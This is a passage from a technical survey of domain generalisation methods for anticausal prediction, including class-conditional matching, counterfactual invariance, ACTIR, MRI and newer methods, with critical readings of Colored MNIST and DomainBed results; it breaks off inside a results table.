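When only prevalence changes in an anticausal task, P(Φ | Y) stays fixed but P(Y | Φ) can change. The main alternative to IRM for such tasks is therefore class-conditional matching.

Li, Tian and colleagues built an early deep-learning version in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks* (2018). For each class, their method trains a discriminator network to predict which environment an example came from, based on its features. It trains the feature network to predict the label and to make the discriminators fail. If the discriminators do no better than guessing, the features don't reveal the hospital among ill patients or among healthy ones.

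Arjovsky and colleagues objected that the appearance of a class can change. Their proof concerns inputs that cause the label, but the problem also arises in anticausal tasks. For example, half the patients at each of two hospitals may have a tumour, but hospital D may see more advanced cases than hospital C.

| | No shadow on the scan | Small shadow | Large shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a tumour, hospital C | 25% | 25% | 50% |
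| Patients with a tumour, hospital D | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Healthy patients, both hospitals | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The frequencies of the three findings among ill patients differ between the hospitals, however the findings are grouped. Exact matching therefore leaves only a constant predictor, even though a large shadow is proof of a tumour in both hospitals. This happens because the label lumps early and late tumours together. A label that recorded the stage might have a stable mechanism.

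### Invariance to a named nuisance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, reach class-conditional matching from a requirement on individual predictions. Let Z be a nuisance factor, such as the room lighting in the retinopathy example. Write X(z) for the input that would have resulted if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance means that a switch in Z alone can never alter the output of the predictor $f$:

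$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))\quad\text{whatever values } z \text{ and } z' \text{ take}.$$

The model must predict the same risk for a patient whether the light was on or off when staff took the photograph. This requirement formalises a common test, in which someone edits an irrelevant part of the input and checks whether the prediction changes.

In an anticausal task, the input splits into three parts:

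- $X_Z^\perp$, which Z does not affect, such as damage to the blood vessels.
- $X_Y^\perp$, which the label does not affect, such as overall brightness.
- $X_{Y\wedge Z}$, which both affect, such as a faint lesion that shows up only if the patient is ill and the light is on.

A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on $X_Z^\perp$. Veitch and colleagues prove that this part of the input is well defined if Z is discrete, and one does not need to specify what it contains.

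The definition is about photographs that nobody took, so it gives no direct test. Veitch and colleagues instead derive a consequence, which they call a signature, that ordinary data can reveal. If the label causes the stable features, then

$$f(X)\perp Z \mid Y.$$

The model's output must be unrelated to the lighting among ill patients and, separately, among healthy ones. If the input causes the label and a hidden common cause links the label to Z, the signature is $f(X)\perp Z$, with no conditioning on the label. If the input causes the label but the link to Z comes from how examples were selected, the signature is again conditional on the label, provided that the association is "purely spurious", meaning that the input adds no information about the label once $X_Z^\perp$ and Z are known.

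Using the wrong signature can make a model worse. Suppose that half the patients are ill and that the light is on for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. A model that ignores the light flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. It therefore flags 74% of the patients photographed with the light on and 26% of the others, which violates $f(X)\perp Z$. A penalty on that difference pushes the model towards flagging ill and healthy patients equally often, or towards using the brightness to flag fewer patients in well-lit photographs, which makes it depend on the factor it should ignore. In one of their text experiments, Veitch and colleagues found that the mismatched penalty made a model more sensitive to the nuisance.

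For a binary label and a binary nuisance, the penalty for an anticausal task is

$$\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\text{MMD}\Big(P(f(X)\mid Z=0,Y=y),\ P(f(X)\mid Z=1,Y=y)\Big).$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between distributions that is zero only if they are equal. Its sample estimate compares the similarity of outputs within each group to their similarity across groups. Training minimises the usual prediction loss plus λ times the MMD estimated on each batch. This works poorly for rare classes. At a prevalence of 1%, a batch of 1,024 patients contains about ten who are ill, and only two of them would have the less common lighting.

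Z is not an environment, although the signature resembles the condition Li and colleagues imposed. Veitch and colleagues call the resemblance "essentially a coincidence". Both values of Z occur within a single dataset, so the method needs only one environment, but the dataset must include Z. If environments differ only in the hidden common cause of Z and the label, the stable features also satisfy $X_Z^\perp\perp E\mid Y$, where E is the environment.

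The two conditions can differ in strength. In the earlier two-clinic example, brightness tracks the disease in the first clinic and contrast does in the second. The sum of brightness and contrast has the same distribution within each class in both clinics, so matching across clinics does not exclude it. A record of the camera and lighting settings could make it possible to exclude the sum, but only if each setting occurs with both ill and healthy patients.

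### What carries over to a new environment

Veitch and colleagues call two environments causally compatible if they share a causal graph and a prevalence, and differ only in the hidden common cause or in the selection of examples. They prove that, among counterfactually invariant predictors, the one with the lowest error in training also has the lowest error in every compatible environment. The proof uses squared error or the logarithmic loss, for which the best such predictor is P(Y | $X_Z^\perp$). By Bayes' rule, this probability depends only on the stable mechanism and the prevalence, which are the same in all compatible environments.

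The theorem needs no further conditions in the anticausal case. When the input and a hidden cause both affect the label, the theorem also requires that the association with Z be purely spurious and that the stable features and the hidden cause contribute additively to the label. Without additivity, the relation between the features and the label could change with the hidden cause. The anticausal task is therefore easier in this theory, unlike in Arjovsky and colleagues'.

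The theorem compares invariant predictors only with each other, and a predictor that isn't invariant may be better everywhere. Suppose the faint lesion is the only useful feature, half the patients are ill, and the light is on for half of each class. A counterfactually invariant predictor must ignore the lesion and guess, which gives 50% accuracy. Diagnosing the disease whenever the lesion appears gives 75% accuracy. This rule raises no false alarms in any compatible clinic, because no healthy patient has the lesion. Veitch and colleagues use the same logical structure to prove that the best invariant predictor does not always have the lowest worst-case error. It does have the lowest worst-case error if the association is purely spurious and every value of Z occurs with more than one label.

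The graph also excludes some ordinary situations, such as one where a patient's age might affect both the blood vessels and whether staff leave the light on. Vessel damage would then be related to the lighting even among ill patients, and the penalty would reduce the model's use of a good feature. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much information in such cases.

### When nobody records the nuisance

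Hospitals rarely record room lighting, and developers may not know which nuisance factors matter. Jiang and Veitch therefore propose ACTIR (anti-causal transportable and invariant representation), which uses several environments instead of requiring Z to be observed. As before, only the distribution of the hidden common cause may change between environments. They also assume that the stable features do not affect the unstable ones, as when one can change the object in a picture without changing the background.

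In environment $e$, ACTIR predicts with

$$f^e(X)=g(X)+M^e h(X).$$

The model outputs a set of log-odds. The function $g$ should capture the stable features and $h$ the unstable ones, while the matrix $M^e$ determines how the model uses the unstable features in environment $e$. For a new clinic with no labels, the model uses $g$ alone.

To separate $g$ from $h$ without seeing Z, Jiang and Veitch use another consequence of the causal graph. If $g$ depends only on stable features and $h$ only on unstable ones, then $g(X)\perp h(X)\mid Y$. Among ill patients, for example, the extent of vessel damage gives no information about brightness. Full conditional independence is hard to measure, so training enforces a simpler condition:

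$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(X)\,\big(h(X)-\mathbb{E}[h(X)\mid Y]\big)\big]=0.$$

This means that the average within-class covariance of $g$ and $h$ is zero. The condition is weak because a positive covariance among ill patients can cancel a negative one among healthy patients, and because two features can be strongly dependent yet have zero covariance.

Both functions share one representation Φ. A fixed matrix $W^b$ selects the coordinates of Φ that make up $g$, and a matrix $W^e$ adds the correction for environment $e$. The full problem is

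$$\min_\Phi\sum_{e}\ \gamma R^e\big((W^b+W^e)\Phi\big)+(1-\gamma)R^e\big(W^b\Phi\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad W^e\in\arg\min_W\ R^e\big((W^b+W)\Phi\big)+\lambda\,C\big(W^b\Phi,\,W\Phi,\,Y\big).$$

$C$ measures the violation of the covariance condition. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the adapted predictor relative to the invariant one during training. Each constraint contains its own minimisation, which Jiang and Veitch replace with a penalty on the gradient, as in IRM.

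To adapt to a new clinic, one keeps Φ fixed and retrains only the final linear layer on a few labelled examples. In the simplest constructed test, ten labelled examples raised accuracy from 75% to 89%, higher than any invariant predictor could reach.

Jiang and Veitch say plainly that training may not recover the right split, because several pairs of $g$ and $h$ can meet the requirements. The two clinics provide an example. Write V for vessel damage, B for brightness and C for contrast. The correct log-odds of disease are V + 2B in the first clinic and V + 2C in the second. The intended solution has $g$ = V and leaves B and C to $h$. But one can also write

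$$V+2B=(V+B+C)+(B-C),\qquad V+2C=(V+B+C)-(B-C).$$

Here $g$ = V + B + C and $h$ = B − C, with $M^e$ equal to 1 in the first clinic and −1 in the second. The two functions are independent within each class, as the method requires, and the adapted predictors are the same as before. The new $g$ is the rule that IRM learns from these two clinics. It scores better on ACTIR's objective than vessel damage alone because it is more accurate in training, but it does badly in the third clinic. ACTIR can thus fail for the same reason as IRM when it has too few environments. Jiang and Veitch leave a guarantee based on diverse environments to future work.

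The assumption that stable features don't affect unstable ones matters too. When Jiang and Veitch violated this assumption in a constructed test, ACTIR was 44% accurate in the new environment, compared with 70% for IRM and 12% for ERM.

### Keeping class averages fixed

A simpler approach matches only the average output within each class. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) derives it as a counterpart to IRM and calls it MRI. IRM requires that small changes to a model's outputs not reduce its error in any environment, which for the usual losses keeps $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)]$ the same everywhere. Under MRI, small changes to the labels must alter the error equally in every environment, which keeps $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid Y]$ fixed instead.

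The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that

$$\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)\,Y]\ \text{ be equal in every environment } e.$$

When the labels 1 and −1 are equally common, this is half the gap between the average outputs for the two classes. For linear predictors, the condition is linear in the weights, so with a convex loss the problem is convex and training can't get stuck at a poor local solution. For squared error, IRMv1's condition is quadratic in the weights, which introduces extra solutions that use unstable features.

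MRI-v1 comes with a guarantee for linear models. Let the prediction be $w_i^\top z_i+w_s^\top z_s$, where $z_i$ holds the stable features and $z_s$ the $d_s$ unstable ones. The stable features contribute the same amount to $\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)Y]$ everywhere, so for any two environments the condition reduces to

$$w_s^\top\big(\mathbb{E}_{e}[z_sY]-\mathbb{E}_{e'}[z_sY]\big)=0.$$

If these differences span all $d_s$ dimensions, which takes more than $d_s$ environments, then $w_s$ must be zero. In the clinic example, the vectors $\mathbb{E}_e[z_sY]$ for brightness and contrast are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first two clinics, so MRI-v1 requires only that the two features have equal weights. Adding the third clinic, whose vector is (−1, 0), forces both weights to zero.

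Rosenfeld and colleagues found that IRM needs the same number of environments in their model. Huh and Baidya's theorem is more general because it doesn't assume Gaussian noise or a binary label. Huh and Baidya also say that IRM offers no meaningful invariance once one restricts the final classifier. That is too strong, since Rosenfeld and colleagues' result guarantees meaningful invariance in that case, although for a narrower family of problems.

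The price is that the distributions of the label and of the stable features must be the same in every environment. If prevalence is $p$ and the average outputs for the two classes are $m_1$ and $m_{-1}$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)Y]=p\,m_1-(1-p)\,m_{-1}.$$

When $p$ changes, a model with stable class averages fails the test unless those averages are equal and opposite. The original condition on $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid Y]$ doesn't have this problem.

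Matching averages can also give odd results when the appearance of a class changes. No useful predictor satisfied exact matching across hospitals C and D. One can satisfy equal averages, but its score for a large shadow must be exactly halfway between its scores for a small shadow and no shadow. The model would then have to treat a large shadow, which no healthy patient has, as weaker evidence of disease than a small one.

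On constructed image tasks, MRI-v1 usually performed close to a model trained without the misleading link. Huh and Baidya note that MRI and IRM both need inputs from different environments to overlap. On two photograph collections with little overlap, neither method clearly outperformed ERM.

### How much the test implies

The signature $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$ is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, as Veitch and colleagues point out. It constrains the distribution of predictions across groups, while counterfactual invariance constrains each individual prediction. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that satisfying the signature does not guarantee any degree of counterfactual invariance.

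Suppose a model flags a photograph if it shows a left eye and the light was on, or a right eye and the light was off. Suppose also that half the photographs show left eyes in each combination of patient health and lighting. The model then flags 50% of every group, so it meets the signature exactly, even though switching the light would reverse every prediction.

Fawkes and Evans work this out for any binary output that depends on a binary Z. In each case, the output is always 0, always 1, equal to Z, or the opposite of Z. Group-level data are not enough to distinguish a population of the first two types from a suitable mixture of all four. If the output is 0 with probability $p$ for both values of Z, the share of cases that would keep the same output if Z changed can be anything from $|1-2p|$ to 1. At $p=\tfrac12$, it can be anything from 0 to 1. They conclude that no set of independence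 conditions alone gives a lower bound on that share.

The formula is somewhat reassuring, since with $p=0.1$ at least 80% of outputs would stay the same if Z changed. More generally, a binary diagnosis can change with the lighting only if it is wrong under one of the two settings. So in the anticausal graph, if a model errs on at most 10% of patients in every combination of class and lighting, a change in lighting can change its diagnosis for at most 20% of patients. But this limit follows from the model's accuracy in each group, and the signature doesn't tighten it.

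The gap matters less for distribution shift than for tests that edit single inputs. In an appendix, Fawkes and Evans prove that if one conditions on suitable variables, independence is equivalent to a weaker form of invariance, in which changing Z leaves the distribution of outputs the same. In the anticausal graph, the label is a suitable variable. In a new clinic with different lighting habits, the outputs for each class have the distribution

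$$P_{e}(f(X)\mid Y)=\sum_z P(f(X)\mid Y,Z=z)\,P_{e}(Z=z\mid Y).$$

If the signature holds exactly, the first factor is the same for every z, so changing the lighting habits doesn't change the error rate within each class. This is true even for the left-eye model, whose error rate is 50% everywhere. The argument holds only if every relevant value of Z appears in both classes during training, and it doesn't cover a new camera that changes the mechanism.

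Another of Fawkes and Evans's results is harder to dismiss, because it limits which inputs an invariant model can use. For almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is counterfactually invariant only if it depends solely on inputs that Z does not affect. If Z affects every input, only constant functions are invariant. For example, if Z is room lighting, it affects nearly every pixel of a photograph, so there might be no stable features. The result also matters for fairness. When Z is a person's sex or race, counterfactual invariance coincides with a standard definition of fairness, and many researchers argue that almost every recorded variable depends on such attributes.

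"Almost all" here means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible models. Real mechanisms can still be exceptions. For example, if a lamp brightens two neighbouring pixels by exactly the same amount, the difference between them does not depend on the lamp. The theorem also does not rule out nearly invariant functions, which may be good enough in practice.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

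*Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) builds on class-conditional matching with ACIA, a method that learns features in two stages. The low-level features keep the effects of both the label and the environment, and the high-level features should keep only the label's effects. Training minimises the error in the worst environment plus two penalties. One is for differences in average features across environments, and the other is for the gap between the average label implied by the features and the average label under an intervention. The theory covers interventions that only partly override a mechanism, such as a new staining procedure that alters the look of tissue without fully determining it. ACIA does not need a detailed causal graph, but it assumes that the label and the environment both cause the input.

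The formula for the first penalty is weaker than the condition it is meant to enforce, because it averages over the classes before comparing environments. Brightness averages 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones in the first clinic, and the reverse in the third. If the classes are equally common, the overall average is zero in both clinics, so the formula would not penalize brightness even though its relationship to illness reverses completely. Behnam and Wang say their implementation compares conditional distributions, which would detect the reversal.

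They also state a guarantee that if the high-level features are independent of the environment given the label, the loss in a new environment exceeds the worst training loss by no more than sampling error. The two hospitals with different prevalence are a counterexample. The sign has the same distribution within each class in both hospitals, yet a model trained only in hospitals like A has about three times as much squared error in B as in A. In the proof, they note that differences in the label's distribution remain, but then treat the resulting error as vanishing when training succeeds. The guarantee needs either equal prevalence, which Veitch and colleagues' theorem also assumes, or some limit on how far prevalence can move.

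ACIA's reported results are very strong:

| Test accuracy | IRM | ACTIR | Best of ten earlier methods | ACIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 85.0% | 78.5% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| Rotated MNIST | 85.5% | 72.0% | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| Ball Agent (positions of simulated balls) | 56.0% | 69.0% | 74.0% | 99.98% |
| Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue from several hospitals) | 52.0% | 60.5% | 65.5% | 84.4% |

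The Colored MNIST task can't be the original, because no stable predictor can exceed 75% accuracy on that version. A score of 99% means the features almost determine the label, which is the easy case for an anticausal task.

Camelyon17 is a more meaningful test, but the baselines look weak. Jiang and Veitch had reported 77.7% for ACTIR and 71.6% for IRM on this dataset, about 17 and 20 points higher than in the table. Two of the ten earlier methods scored 39% on this two-class problem, and the comparison doesn't include ERM. Differences in the set-up may explain some of the low scores. ACIA's 84.4% would still beat Jiang and Veitch's figure for ACTIR, though by 7 points instead of 24.

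Behnam and Wang's 2026 method, called SaCRL, relaxes the assumption that the task is anticausal. If $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$ measure how badly the features violate the three conditions described earlier, the penalty is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{k=1}^{3}e^{-\beta V_k}.$$

For large β this is close to the smallest of the three. Training starts with a small β and raises it later, so that noisy early estimates don't commit the model to one structure. An extension chooses a condition separately for each feature, which would suit hospital records that mix causes and effects of a disease.

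The method's main theorem says that it picks the right structure with a probability of at least

$$1-6\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\eta^2}{2048\,\kappa^4}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples per environment and κ bounds the similarity function that measures dependence. The gap η is the smallest violation of a wrong condition by any representation that predicts well enough. With κ = 1 and η = 0.1, a 95% guarantee takes nearly a million examples per environment. In simulations the method needed far fewer.

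The gap can also be zero. On Colored MNIST with balanced classes, the digit's shape satisfies all three conditions. If shape predicts well enough to qualify, the minimum violation of every wrong condition is zero. If it doesn't, the right condition can't be satisfied either. The theorem doesn't cover either case.

Taking the smallest violation also lets a representation that records only colour avoid the penalty. Red and green digits are equally common in both training environments, so such a representation satisfies the condition of equal P(Φ). Behnam and Wang report that SaCRL chose the anticausal structure in 92% of runs on this dataset and reached 45.2% accuracy in the test environment, against 27.2% for ERM. Guessing would give about 50%, so even SaCRL, the best of their five methods, still relied on colour.

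The results on photographs are better. With a fixed, pretrained image network, SaCRL averaged 64.3% on PACS against ERM's 62.2%, 78.7% on VLCS (photographs from four collections) against 74.3%, and 59.6% on OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) against 56.5%. Behnam and Wang chose the penalty weight by accuracy in the test environment, which favours SaCRL because ERM has no such weight to tune. When they trained the whole network on one PACS split, SaCRL lost its advantage, scoring 95.0% to ERM's 95.1% and IRM's 95.2%. Accuracy on that split was already close to its ceiling, so the comparison could hardly have revealed a difference.

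## Experiments on data built so that the right answer is known

In real data such as X-rays, nobody knows for certain which features are stable. If a method scores poorly, it may have relied on an unstable feature, or the stable features may not predict much. Researchers can distinguish these two explanations on data they build themselves, because they choose which features are stable and can calculate the best score those features allow. Most such tests of IRM are based on Colored MNIST, the benchmark Arjovsky and colleagues published with the method.

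### Colored MNIST

They made it from the MNIST digits in four steps:

1. Give each image a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, flipping it with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test.
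4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The shape of the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in both the training and test data. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test set.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
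| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM closed 89% of the gap between ERM and the network given no colour information. ERM probably reached its training accuracy of 87.4% by memorising some of the randomly flipped labels, because the best rule for the pooled training data is to follow the colour, which is right for only 85% of images.

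IRM's predictor was only roughly invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 at each level of the network's output, with one curve for each of the three environments. IRM's curves lay closer together than ERM's, but they separated at extreme outputs. Few images produce such outputs, and Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that this makes the differences too hard to measure for the penalty to correct them.

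The test environment is also extreme. Predicting from colour is more accurate than predicting from shape whenever the colour agrees with the label more than 75% of the time, so ERM would still be the better choice in a new environment that resembled the training ones.

### Which comes first, the digit or the label?

In Colored MNIST, the label is generated from the digit, and the colour from the label. This makes it a mixed task like the three-variable example, in which the stable feature is a cause of the label and the unstable feature is an effect. IRM's success here shows that it can make a network rely on a cause rather than an effect. It is less direct evidence about the X-ray and biopsy example, where the useful features are all effects.

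The data alone don't determine the causal direction, though. Huh and Baidya note that either direction fits the data as long as the label's distribution is the same in every environment.

Suppose that 70% of the labels in a new environment are 1. If the digit causes the label, this environment must contain more high digits, but a low digit still has a 25% chance of label 1. If the label causes the digit, that chance rises to 44%. Colored MNIST can therefore substitute for a fully anticausal task only if label prevalence is the same in every environment.

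### Four origins for the same misleading colour

Ahuja and colleagues tested whether it matters how the colour comes to predict the label. They built four versions:

- **Covariate shift.** Colour the digits at random, then keep most of the images whose colour matches the label and discard most of the others. In the test, do the reverse.
- **Anticausal.** Copy the colour from the label, as in the original.
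- **Confounded.** Copy the colour from the random event that decides whether the label is flipped.
- **Hybrid.** Copy the colour from the label with probability 0.8, and otherwise from the flip.

| Test error | ERM, 5,000 samples | IRM, 5,000 | ERM, 30,000 | IRM, 30,000 | ERM, 60,000 | IRM, 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 23.9% | 28.9% | 9.9% | 11.2% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| Anticausal | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.9% | 49.6% | 72.0% | 32.8% |
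| Confounded | 67.9% | 67.6% | 67.3% | 47.0% | 67.6% | 44.9% |
| Hybrid | 62.9% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 35.0% | 59.7% | 32.8% |

Under covariate shift, more data is enough for ERM to do well, and IRM has no advantage over it. In the other three versions, more data improves IRM but hardly improves ERM. Ahuja and colleagues' theory predicts both results.

The covariate-shift version also differs from the others in having no label noise, which may account for part of ERM's success there. The digit determines the label, so a network can classify every image correctly from the digit alone, whereas in the other versions the colour adds information that the digit lacks. The absence of label noise also makes this version the closest of the four to ordinary annotated images, where Eric expected ERM to do well.

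IRM did worst on the confounded version, where its error of 44.9% was only slightly better than guessing. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that this kind of correlation needs more data to remove. The way the data was built may explain why. The colour alone is unrelated to the label here. It indicates only whether the label was flipped, so a network can exploit it only by combining it with the digit. Removing the colour's influence then means undoing that combination without losing the digit.

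IRM needed a lot of data. With 5,000 images it had no advantage in the anticausal version, and with 30,000 it was still no better than chance. Memorisation may be the reason. IRM trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 512 images, which is roughly 100 passes through 5,000 images but only about ten through 60,000. Guo and colleagues show that the IRMv1 penalty is zero for a model whose output equals the label. A network that has memorised its training labels therefore incurs no penalty on the training data, whatever features it uses on other data.

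### Linear simulations

The other experiment in Arjovsky and colleagues' paper extends the three-variable example. The cause and the effect each have ten dimensions, and three training environments differ in how noisy the variables are. They varied three things:

- whether a hidden variable also influenced the causes, the label and the effects;
- whether the changing noise was in the label or in its effects;
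- whether the learner saw the variables themselves or a scrambled mixture.

IRM recovered the true coefficients more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in all eight combinations, usually beating ERM by orders of magnitude. Invariant causal prediction was too conservative and rejected most of the real causes along with the effects.

These tasks are also mixed, and a method scores well by putting the right weights on the causes and zero weight on the effects.

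Ahuja and colleagues ran linear versions of their four set-ups with two training environments and measured the squared distance between the learned coefficients and the correct ones. Under covariate shift neither method was consistently better, though ERM had the lower error with 2,000 samples (0.018 against 0.035 for IRM). In the confounded version IRM had a much lower error with 50 samples (0.59 against 1.48 for ERM), but both errors were 0.07 by 2,000 samples. ERM's permanent bias was small in that set-up, so IRM had little to remove. When the inputs included effects of the label, IRM kept its advantage. In the confounded version of the coloured digits, by contrast, IRM's advantage had appeared only with more data. IRM's benefit therefore depends on the strength of the unstable correlation and the difficulty of the learning problem, as well as on the causal structure.

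### Tests in which the label comes first

Jiang and Veitch built a fully anticausal test, in which a label with two equally common classes generates two bits. The stable bit agrees with the label 75% of the time. The unstable bit agrees with it 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% of the time in the test environment. ERM's test accuracy was 10.0%, while IRM reached 74.9% and ACTIR 74.8%, almost the 75% that the stable bit alone allows. IRM can evidently solve a fully anticausal task if prevalence is fixed and the unstable feature is a single bit.

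On coloured digits with the same rates of agreement, ERM reached 28.2% accuracy, IRM 60.0% and ACTIR 70.3%. IRM's accuracy probably dropped because a network learns colour from an image much more easily than shape. With ten labelled examples from the test environment, ACTIR rose to 85.3%, while IRM stayed at 60.2%. ACTIR scored higher than any invariant predictor could because it was able to learn that each colour now went with the opposite label.

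IRM did much worse on another fully anticausal version. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020) coloured images of the digits 5, 6 and 9, with two colours for each digit in training. They tested IRM on two of the digits, using either four environments, each with a single colour per digit, or two environments that mixed each digit's colours in the ratios 60:40 and 40:60. IRM never did better than ERM, although a network trained on greyscale images worked perfectly.

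Galstyan and colleagues had expected IRM to apply, at least in theory, but each colour in their training data appears on only one digit, so colour predicts the label perfectly in every environment. A rule based on colour therefore meets IRM's condition exactly, and adding more environments of this kind would not exclude it. IRM's failure here comes from this design, so it is weak evidence about anticausal tasks in general.

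Galstyan and colleagues' own method is a form of class-conditional matching that uses each image's recorded colour. In principle it has the same weakness. Each digit has its own pair of colours, so a feature that identifies only the pair is constant within each class, and matching can't exclude it. In practice the network learned the shapes before the colours, so the result depended on when training stopped. The model that did best on familiar colours was 34% accurate on images with the colours reassigned to different digits, while the model that did best on entirely new colours was 96% accurate. They found no reliable way to choose a model without such data.

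### How much depends on the settings

The original Colored MNIST result has a similar problem. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across all environments, including the test environment, but chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues instead ran both methods 100 times with random settings from the same ranges. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, so its advantage doesn't come only from favourable selection. But the IRMv1 network that scored best on the training objective did notably worse in the test than a model that always predicts 0, so the training data don't identify the networks that do well.

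The most reassuring replication is by Ahuja and colleagues, who chose the penalty weight using only the training environments and reached 67.2% accuracy with 60,000 images, almost exactly the original result. But they took the network's architecture and the step at which the large penalty begins (step 190) from the original work, so some information from the test environment may have carried over.

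Jiang and Veitch chose their settings with a separate validation environment. For the coloured digits, colour agreed with the label 20% of the time in that environment, close to the 10% in the test. A model that follows the colour scores badly there, so this procedure favours any setting that weakens the colour's influence. To do the same, someone deploying a model would need labelled data from a place where the misleading correlation had already reversed, and they could add those data to the training set. Because every method had the same help, the ranking of the methods is more reliable than their accuracies.

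The optimisation method can matter even more. Huh and Baidya compared the usual penalty with an augmented Lagrangian, which also keeps a running total of how far the model has violated the constraint. This allows training to enforce the constraint without an enormous penalty weight. They used three classification tests:

- Shape-Texture, in which each image combines a coarse wave pattern whose direction is a stable feature and a fine one whose direction is unstable.
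- The original Colored MNIST.
- A version of Colored MNIST with less label noise.

In the table, "loss" is the logarithmic loss in the test environment. A model that always predicts a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69.

| Training method | Shape-Texture accuracy | Colored MNIST accuracy | Colored MNIST loss | Low-noise accuracy | Low-noise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on data without the misleading correlation | 86% | 74% | 0.58 | 94% | 0.24 |
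| ERM | 50% | 10% | 1.44 | 80% | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, penalty | 52% | 23% | 0.69 | 52% | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 77% | 66% | 0.69 | 91% | 0.47 |
| MRI-v1, penalty | 85% | 63% | 0.66 | 86% | 0.40 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 86% | 65% | 0.64 | 90% | 0.29 |

(Huh and Baidya describe the low-noise version as having 10% label noise, which would cap the first row at 90%. The reported 94% suggests that the real figure was nearer 5%.)

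Changing the optimiser raised IRMv1's accuracy from 23% to 66% on the original benchmark. With the ordinary penalty, training often drove the network towards giving the same output for every image, which makes the penalty zero. Its 23% accuracy suggests that the little variation left in its outputs mostly followed the colour. MRI-v1 was much less sensitive to the optimiser, but with the better optimiser it was no more accurate than IRMv1 on either set of digits.

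On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 with the better optimiser gave the right answer 66% of the time, but its loss was no better than that of always predicting 50%. Huh and Baidya explain this with the two-bit version of the task. A linear rule that gives shape more weight than colour gives the same yes-or-no answers as shape alone, no matter how close the two weights are. A predictor can therefore look invariant when judged by accuracy, even though its probabilities still change with the colour. Most papers on Colored MNIST report accuracy, so they may overstate how much of the colour's influence their methods removed.

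### Changing the noise, the environments and the prevalence

IRMv1 fails on Kamath and colleagues' two-bit task with 10% label noise, and adding training environments helps only if the colour's flip rate, averaged over all of them, is between 0.29 and 0.71. IRMv1 therefore finds the right rule only if the colour is, on average, a fairly poor guide to the label, which is also when ERM gains less from using it. The failure also occurs with the logistic loss instead of squared error, at 5% label noise and colour flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2.

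*Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) used a version of the benchmark with 20% label noise and 2,500 images per environment, and found that the performance of invariant learning closely tracked how much the training environments differed. Two fairly similar environments are enough in the original benchmark because its unstable feature is a single bit.

But IRM's task is harder when the training environments are easy to tell apart, as Guo and colleagues found with their three-colour version. They argue that the original benchmark hides this problem because its training environments are so alike. In the original, an image's training environment can be guessed correctly from its shape and colour only 52.5% of the time. In the three-colour version on which IRM fell to 58%, it can be guessed correctly from colour alone 81.5% of the time, so a network can easily learn features that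 separate the environments.

Guo and colleagues also created a series of training sets between the original and the hardest three-colour version, and IRM's accuracy fell gradually as the sets approached the hardest version. They compared IRM with a method that ignores the recorded environments and infers its own. That method scored 43% in the setting where IRM scored 58%, so the recorded environments were useful even when IRM used them poorly.

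Across this series, the prevalence of class 1 also changed, from 50% in both training environments to 90% in one and 10% in the other. Because the colours changed too, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the damage came from prevalence. Wang and Veitch's test with three binary variables is more informative about the effect of prevalence, because reweighting the classes was enough to fix IRM there.

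## Evidence from real images and patient records

Nobody can calculate the best score that stable features allow on photographs or medical scans, so studies of real data train several methods on some sources, test them on a held-out source, and compare their scores with ERM's. Most of these comparisons have found little difference. Whether that counts against invariant predictors depends on how the labels arose and whether any correlation in the test source had changed enough to hurt performance.

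### Photographs with labels from annotators

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the four inventors of IRM, ran what became the standard comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built DomainBed, a test suite with nine training methods and seven image datasets. Two datasets contain digits (Colored MNIST and a rotated version of MNIST), and the other five contain photographs and drawings (PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet). For every held-out environment, they tried 20 random settings per method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

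The results depend a little on how one chooses each method's settings, so they tried three rules. These are the average test accuracies on the five collections of photographs and drawings:

| Rule for choosing settings | ERM | IRM | Class-conditional matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on spare data from the training environments | 63.8% | 62.5% | 62.6% |
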